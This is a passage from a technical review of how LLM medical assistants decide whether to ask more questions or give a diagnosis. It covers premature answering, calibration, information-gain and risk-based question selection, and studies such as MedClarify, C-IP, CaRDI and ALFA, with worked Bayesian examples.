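The figures for all models together overstate the predictor's performance, because its inputs included which model gave the answer, and some models were wrong far more often than others. For single models, the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was about 0.67 with progress alone, 0.74 with confidence added and 0.80 with all the inputs. A designer would also need cases with known answers to train such a predictor. Like most tests of medical confidence, this one measures whether the predictor can detect a wrong answer, not whether it can detect an incomplete history.

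The decision to answer was unstable in other ways. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the facts that came before the point of sufficiency, the outcome changed in 29.0–52.9% of cases. Much of this came from runs that stopped early and so received different facts. But among pairs of runs that reached that point with the same facts and very similar probabilities, up to a fifth still ended differently. In another test, the model's next response differed in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons depending on whether the researchers repeated an earlier fact or added an irrelevant remark, such as that the weather was sunny.

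### Reasoning before each decision

The evidence is mostly against letting a model reason before it decides. According to Presacan and colleagues' summary, *AbstentionBench* found that training models to reason cut abstention by 24% on average, and that letting them reason for longer made the problem worse.

Feng and colleagues found a far larger effect. With reasoning switched on, each of the seven models they tested answered too early in 94–100% of cases. For Qwen3.8-27B, early answers rose from 36.6% to 94.1%, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. Calibration also got worse in every model.

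Those figures may exaggerate how much reasoning changes a single decision. The model has about 20 chances to answer before the evidence is sufficient. If it answers with probability $p$ at each of them, the chance of an early answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^{20}.$$

Raising $p$ from 2.3% to 13% increases the share of cases with an early answer from 37% to 94%. So even with reasoning on, the model may have waited correctly at about seven out of eight opportunities. A consultation with five questions would give it far fewer opportunities to answer early, but that increase in $p$ would still be serious.

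Other results are less clear. In Safe-Psych, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a diagnosis for 24.2% of the insufficient notes without reasoning, 18.9% with a small amount and 23.2% with much more. If there were 95 such notes, the counts were 23, 18 and 22, and the differences could easily be chance. With or without reasoning, the model also withheld most of the diagnoses it should have made. The Qwen models in MedAbstain abstained slightly less often with reasoning switched off. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a designer should test the system with reasoning on and off.

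### Reducing both errors

Making a model more cautious can sometimes reduce one type of error without increasing the other. Feng and colleagues built a system that searches published case reports for findings that distinguish similar diseases. The model proposes a diagnosis, then reviews it in a separate conversation, where it has to quote the patient facts that support it. A program checks that the quotations are real. The model can answer only if the review finds no gap that could change the diagnosis.

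The table gives percentages of all cases, first for the model alone and then with this system.

| Model | Too early | Never answered | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 | 60.9 → 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 | 42.9 → 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 | 50.9 → 62.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 | 60.2 → 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 | 34.2 → 85.3 |

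Both error rates fell in all five models, but the size of the gains is uncertain because the baseline rates are unstable. Kimi-K2.6 on its own answered too early in 49.6% of cases in this test but in only 17.0% in the timing test.

Claude Opus 4.8 on its own never answered in 59.8% of cases. In a different test, its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, chose an option in more than 80% of the exam questions that had no correct one. The two tests differ in almost everything, including the instructions, so neither result alone shows that a model is generally too hasty or too hesitant.

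Most of the improvement in timing seems to come from medical knowledge rather than the review. In a smaller test on 200 cases, removing the case reports raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers from 15.0% to 47.0%, while removing the review raised it only to 19.5%. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern. KnowGuard's results also suggest that medical knowledge improves timing. A model that knows which finding separates two diseases can more easily notice that nobody has mentioned it.

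### Records of real patients

All these tests use exam questions, written conversations or edited case records. But *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the health records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to find problems with the patients' medication and propose what to do, and a clinician graded its work.

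The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who didn't, but it identified all the problems and the right response for only 46.9% of patients. Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Failures to account for context outnumbered factual errors six to one, and one of the five patterns they describe is overconfidence in uncertain situations.

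The model in the study could not ask questions. It received only coded entries, without the doctors' written notes, and had to give its recommendations in a single reply. The codes could also be uninformative. Patients' medication changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that doctors had coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. Much of what the model needed was probably in the written notes or known only to the patient, so a better confidence score could at most have indicated that something was missing.

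## Whether the next question is worth asking

With a confidence trigger, the AI decides whether to ask another question without checking which questions are available, so it may ask one when no reply would help. It could instead estimate how much the best available question would help, and answer without asking if the benefit is too small.

### One question and three diagnoses

The usual measure of a question's worth is how much doubt it removes, which Abbasian and colleagues' program calculated for equally likely diagnoses. If a model instead gives each diagnosis $d$ its own probability $p_d$, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy $H = -\sum_d p_d \log_2 p_d$. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply $r$:

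$$\text{gain} = H_{\text{now}} - \sum_r P(r)\,H_{\text{after } r}$$

Suppose a patient has stomach pain, and the model gives appendicitis a probability of 50%, gastroenteritis 40% and a urinary tract infection 10%. Suppose also that diarrhoea affects 70% of patients with gastroenteritis and 20% of those with either of the other two. If the model asks about diarrhoea, the chance of a "yes" is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.40$. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by how likely the reply would be if that diagnosis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

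| | Appendicitis | Gastroenteritis | Urinary infection | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.361 bits |
| After "yes" (40% chance) | 25% | 70% | 5% | 1.076 bits |
| After "no" (60% chance) | 67% | 20% | 13% | 1.242 bits |

The expected information gain is $1.361 - (0.4 \times 1.076 + 0.6 \times 1.242) = 0.185$ bits. Asking the question would also raise the model's chance of being right from 50% to $0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.667 = 68\%$, because the model would switch its diagnosis to gastroenteritis after a "yes".

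Now suppose that urinating is painful for every patient with a urinary infection and for nobody else. Asking about this pain has an expected gain of 0.469 bits, more than twice as much. But it raises the chance of being right only to 60%, because nine times out of ten the reply is "no" and the model still has to choose between appendicitis and gastroenteritis. Any reduction in doubt lowers entropy, but accuracy improves only if a reply can change which diagnosis is most likely.

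A stopping rule can use the benefit directly. Write $R$ for the expected harm of giving the best answer available at a given moment, and $c$ for the cost of the question. The model should ask its best question only if

$$R_{\text{now}} - \sum_r P(r)\,R_{\text{after } r} > c.$$

If a diagnosis does harm only when it is wrong, asking about diarrhoea is worthwhile when a wrong diagnosis is worse than the burden of answering about six questions, and asking about painful urination when it is worse than the burden of answering ten. Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this rule judges each possible step separately, so it can count a blood test as a greater burden than a question.

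The simple version looks only one question ahead, though. Two questions can be decisive together even when neither is useful alone, so a system may have to plan several turns ahead.

### MedClarify's choice of questions

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built a system that chooses questions mainly by information gain. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model lists five possible diagnoses, with a confidence score for each.
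2. The model writes questions that compare the leading diagnosis with each alternative, plus one that explores diseases missing from the list.
3. For each question, it writes a new list of diagnoses on the assumption that the patient says "yes", and another for "no".
4. The system asks the question with the best score and uses Bayes' rule to combine the new evidence with the earlier probabilities.

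The score adapts information gain to medicine:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,\text{IG} + 0.35\,\text{Div} + 0.15\,\text{Con}$$

IG is the information gain. Div is higher when the answers "yes" and "no" point to less closely related diseases, judged by their chapters in the International Classification of Diseases. Separating heart disease from digestive disease scores higher than separating two kinds of pneumonia. Con is higher when the probabilities stay spread over several diagnoses, which should keep the system from settling on an early guess. Con partly works against IG, which rewards concentrated probabilities.

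MedClarify's version of IG gives "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, whatever their probability. This changes little for the diarrhoea question (0.202 bits instead of 0.185). For the question about painful urination, it gives 0.865 bits instead of 0.469, because a reply with a one-in-ten chance gets half the weight. This may lead the system to ask more about unlikely diseases, which is useful if they are dangerous but otherwise wastes questions.

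In one example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A version of MedClarify without the scoring asked ten questions, mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome, a group of heart emergencies. The full version also asked about vomiting, alcohol and pain spreading to his back, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 cases, hiding everything except the patient's basic details and main symptom. The table gives percentage accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B. "Ordinary questions" means the same model wrote its questions without scoring them.

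| Cases | No questions | Ordinary questions | MedClarify | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | 8.7 | 28.0 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| MediQ | 26.0 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| MedQA | 15.2 | 44.3 | 48.4 | 49.9 |

On average, ordinary questions raised accuracy by 21.2 percentage points. MedClarify added another 5.7 points, which recovered most of the remaining loss. Its advantage over ordinary questions was smaller with GPT-5.1 on the MediQ cases, at 2.3 points, or three of 129 patients.

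The 5.7 points may not all come from better questions. Wong and colleagues say the systems differ only in how they choose questions, but they also credit Bayesian updating for part of MedClarify's faster fall in entropy.

MedClarify uses confidence to decide when to stop, even though it assigns no penalty to asking a question. It answers when its confidence in the leading diagnosis passes 97%, when that diagnosis is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the next one, or after ten turns. It asked 8.96 questions on average, compared with 9.81 for the ordinary version. Both averages are so close to the limit that the results provide little evidence about when to stop.

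### Prediction sets instead of entropy

An estimate of information gain is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to identify another model's secret animal from 20 possibilities. The entropy calculated from the guessing model's token probabilities stayed roughly level throughout the game, even as the model gathered more facts, which makes this entropy a poor guide to what to ask next.

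Their method, C-IP, replaces entropy with the size of a conformal prediction set, the list of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. For each possible question, it estimates the average size of the set after the reply, then asks the question with the smallest average. The justification is an upper limit on entropy,

$$H \leq \lambda_\alpha + (1-\alpha_N)\log \mathbb{E}\,|\text{set}|,$$

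where $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\alpha_N$ depend on the accepted error rate, the number of calibration cases and, for $\lambda_\alpha$, the number of possible answers. Smaller sets lower the limit, though not necessarily the entropy itself.

The guarantee behind the sets no longer holds when questions depend on earlier answers. To keep it, Chan and colleagues would need enough calibration cases for every possible chain of questions. With 20 questions to choose from at each of five turns, there are about 3.2 million chains, so they call this intractable. Instead, they calibrate one threshold for each turn, using histories with questions that were either chosen at random or written by a prompted model. The guarantee then holds on average over histories generated the same way.

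In use, however, C-IP picks each question based on the previous replies, so its histories come from a different distribution. It also chooses when to stop. Chan and colleagues present the sets as a way to estimate uncertainty and leave control of the final error rate to future work.

They also confuse having nothing left to learn with being certain. In theory, the method stops when no question has any information gain, which they equate with zero entropy. But if two diagnoses are equally likely and no question can separate them, every question has zero gain while the entropy is still one bit.

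C-IP was tested with Llama 3.1 8B on 615 MediQ questions from internal medicine, paediatrics and neurology. In internal medicine and paediatrics, it was more accurate at each turn than the same method with ordinary entropy, and its prediction sets contained the right answer about as often as intended, although this was not guaranteed. In neurology, which had only 36 calibration cases, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the sets contained the right answer less often than intended.

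Asking questions was easier in the test than it would be in a clinic. Chan and colleagues turned every fact in a patient's record into a question, so every question the model could choose had an answer. The list of questions also gives clues to what the exam's writer thought important.

How much information a reply can contain may matter more than how the system measures uncertainty. In the animal game, changing replies from "yes" or "no" to free text raised accuracy from 37% to 83% with C-IP, and from 31% to 65% with ordinary entropy. Asking a patient to describe the pain may be more useful than finding the ideal yes-or-no question about it.

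### Planning by risk

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, come closest to weighing a question's benefits against its drawbacks. They argue that choosing questions to reduce uncertainty ignores which diseases remain possible. For example, an answer that makes acid reflux more likely can raise the AI's confidence without settling whether acute coronary syndrome can be ruled out.

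Their system, CaRDI, gives a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives that a clinician should keep in mind. Its loss is

$$L = 0.5 \times (\text{1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong}) + 0.5 \times (\text{share of alternatives omitted}),$$

with severe diseases counting double in the omitted share. Each question costs 0.02, so a wrong leading diagnosis is as bad as 25 questions. If a question affects only the leading diagnosis, it has to raise the chance of being right by more than four percentage points to be worth asking. In the example with stomach pain, asking about diarrhoea would easily qualify.

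The system estimates the loss from its probabilities, then adds a correction because the estimate can be too low. Zhou and colleagues set the correction for each turn by running 441 held-out cases and measuring how far the real loss exceeded the estimate. The correction is large enough to cover about 90% of those cases. A planner simulates up to two more questions and their possible replies. It then compares the loss from stopping now with the corrected loss after those questions plus a penalty for asking them.

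Zhou and colleagues tested CaRDI on 490 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, with 49 possible diseases. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B. BED-LLM is an existing method that chooses questions by expected information gain.

| Method | Right diagnosis | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 33.1% | 0 |
| C-IP | 72.0% | 4.1 |
| BED-LLM | 87.4% | 4.0 |
| CaRDI, planning by entropy | 96.6% | 4.0 |
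| CaRDI, planning by risk | 96.4% | 3.6 |

CaRDI is just as accurate when it plans by entropy, so planning by risk doesn't explain its lead over BED-LLM. A more likely cause is its statistical model of diseases and symptoms, which Zhou and colleagues fitted to 100,000 DDXPlus cases. The language model has a weight of only 2% in the initial probabilities, and replacing it with either of two others changed accuracy by less than half a point.

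Planning by risk improved the list of alternatives. The share of patients whose list omitted a severe possibility fell from 39.0% to 29.9%, and the average loss fell by 21.5%. These gains are worthwhile, particularly because they came with fewer questions. CaRDI's much larger reduction in loss compared with other systems is harder to interpret, because CaRDI lists 15.2 diagnoses on average, while one competitor lists 3.8. When each listed three diagnoses, CaRDI's loss was only about 13% lower than that competitor's.

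The correction is guaranteed only for a turn fixed in advance, which is the same limitation C-IP has. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating on random questions may not match how the system behaves in use, so they also tested the correction when the system chose when to stop. The real loss exceeded the corrected estimate for 6.9% of patients, within the intended 10%. Without the correction, the figure was 37.4%. This is reassuring only for patients from the same synthetic collection.

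### More certain but wrong

Zhou and colleagues describe a case that shows how certainty differs from correctness. The patient has a cough, and the correct diagnosis is viral pharyngitis (a viral sore throat). The *normalised entropy* starts at 0.718. This is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, so 1 would mean that every diagnosis is equally likely.

| | Planning by entropy | Planning by risk |
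|---|---|---|
| Question | Do you have pain related to your reason for coming? | Have you been sweating much more than usual? |
| Reply | Yes | No |
| Normalised entropy | 0.718 → 0.624 | 0.718 → 0.723 |
| Leading diagnosis | Upper respiratory tract infection (wrong) | Viral pharyngitis (right) |

A reply can make a system more certain without making it more correct, or the reverse. If the scale covers all 49 diseases, the reply about pain reduced the uncertainty from the equivalent of about 16 equally likely diagnoses to 11, while the reply about sweating left it at about 17. A system that measured its progress by entropy would rate the question about pain as useful and the one about sweating as wasted, although only the reply about sweating put the right diagnosis first.

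This is a single case chosen to illustrate the point, and luck may have helped, since neither planner knew what the reply would be. The two diseases are also similar enough that confusing them would rarely cause serious harm.

A test on 980 patients gives better evidence, because each planner chose only one question before the system had to give a diagnosis. Planning by risk raised diagnostic accuracy by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5), although average normalised entropy after the reply differed by only 0.001. The gain was 6.8 points among the patients whose diagnoses were most uncertain at the start. The advantage in accuracy disappeared over a full consultation (see the table for the 490 patients), probably because later questions made up for a poorer first one. The choice of planner therefore matters most when a patient will answer only one or two questions.

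Zhou and colleagues also adapted CaRDI to MediQ's multiple-choice questions, where it was right 66.9% of the time, against 63.5% for a method that plans by uncertainty. Both methods asked roughly six questions. The test penalized wrong answers but not extra questions. Without a penalty for asking, a system with consistent probabilities never has a reason to stop, because one more reply can't lower its expected chance of being right. Something other than that trade-off must have ended these consultations, such as the different corrections at each turn or a lack of unused facts. The test is therefore better evidence for how CaRDI chooses questions than for how it decides to stop.

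### Better questions with the same trigger

All these systems change how the model chooses its questions, and most also change when it stops asking. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the two in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*. They kept MediQ's abstention step (the five-point confidence scale with a written reason) and final decision step, both running on Llama 3.1 8B, and replaced only the model that writes the questions.

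The ALFA method trains the question writer using real follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, an online health forum. A larger model rewrites each question to be better or worse in one of six respects: clarity, focus, how easily the patient can answer, medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and avoiding wording that favours one diagnosis. The question writer then learns to prefer the better version in each pair.

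Training an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for the patient raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.1% on 302 multiple-choice questions based on forum conversations, which is 56.6% fewer errors. Training on the human questions alone, without the rewritten pairs, raised it to 85.1%. In a smaller model, leaving out the training against biased wording lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 81.8%, the largest drop from removing any single attribute.

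On this task, a large part of the problem was what the model asked, which fits MediQ's finding that written reasons helped mainly by improving the questions. The final decision step got 86.8% right when it received the full record, and the system with ALFA reached about the same accuracy, so even a perfect rule for when to stop could have done little more than shorten the conversations. Li, Mun and colleagues attribute the results above 86.8% to questions that guide the model's reasoning, but 88.1% is only four more right answers out of 302, which could be chance.

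Timing may still matter despite this result. Even with the same trigger, conversations can stop at different points, because better replies can raise confidence sooner and poor ones can prolong the conversation. No matching experiment improved the trigger while leaving the questions unchanged. The forum questions may also leave less room for better timing than hospital cases, where stopping before learning a key fact can change the diagnosis.

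Highly rated questions don't always lead to better diagnoses. GPT-4o preferred the questions from one version of ALFA to those of the untrained model 98% of the time, while another version won 65% of its comparisons. But the first version led to lower diagnostic accuracy, 84.4% against 86.8% for the second. Li, Mun and colleagues suggest that the forum records often lacked answers to the better questions because they covered only what people had originally asked. Designers should therefore judge questions by how much the replies improve the diagnosis, taking into account how often patients can answer.

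### Calibration returns in the value of a question

Choosing questions by their value still requires good probabilities. A confidence trigger uses only the probability that the leading diagnosis is right, while a question's value depends on the probability of every diagnosis and of each possible reply given each diagnosis, so there are more estimates to get wrong.

An overconfident model might give the patient with stomach pain a 90% chance of appendicitis, 8% of gastroenteritis and 2% of a urinary infection, when the true probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. If it asks about diarrhoea and the patient says "yes", its probability for appendicitis falls only to 75%. Neither reply would change its diagnosis, so the model calculates that the question has no value and gives its diagnosis without asking. With the true probabilities, the question would have raised the chance of a correct diagnosis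 by 18 percentage points. If the model's probabilities and the true ones were swapped, the model would calculate an 18-point gain from a question that couldn't improve the diagnosis.

The three diagnoses are in the same order in both sets, but information gain and a 97% threshold both depend on the size of the scores. This is a problem for Wong and colleagues' claim that MedClarify's confidence scores only need to rank the diagnoses and don't have to be calibrated, though ranking may be enough for the system to beat ordinary questioning. MedClarify's calibration error was 16 percentage points, much lower than the ordinary version's 37 but still large for a system that stops asking at 97%. Feng and colleagues found even larger errors in models' own probabilities on partial case reports.

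On DDXPlus, CaRDI mostly uses statistics from 100,000 labelled cases instead of the language model's probabilities. A clinic doing the same would need records of which symptoms each patient had, which they didn't have, and the final diagnosis. Ordinary notes often leave out symptoms that nobody asked about, and a system that treated those gaps as "no" would misjudge which questions are worth asking.
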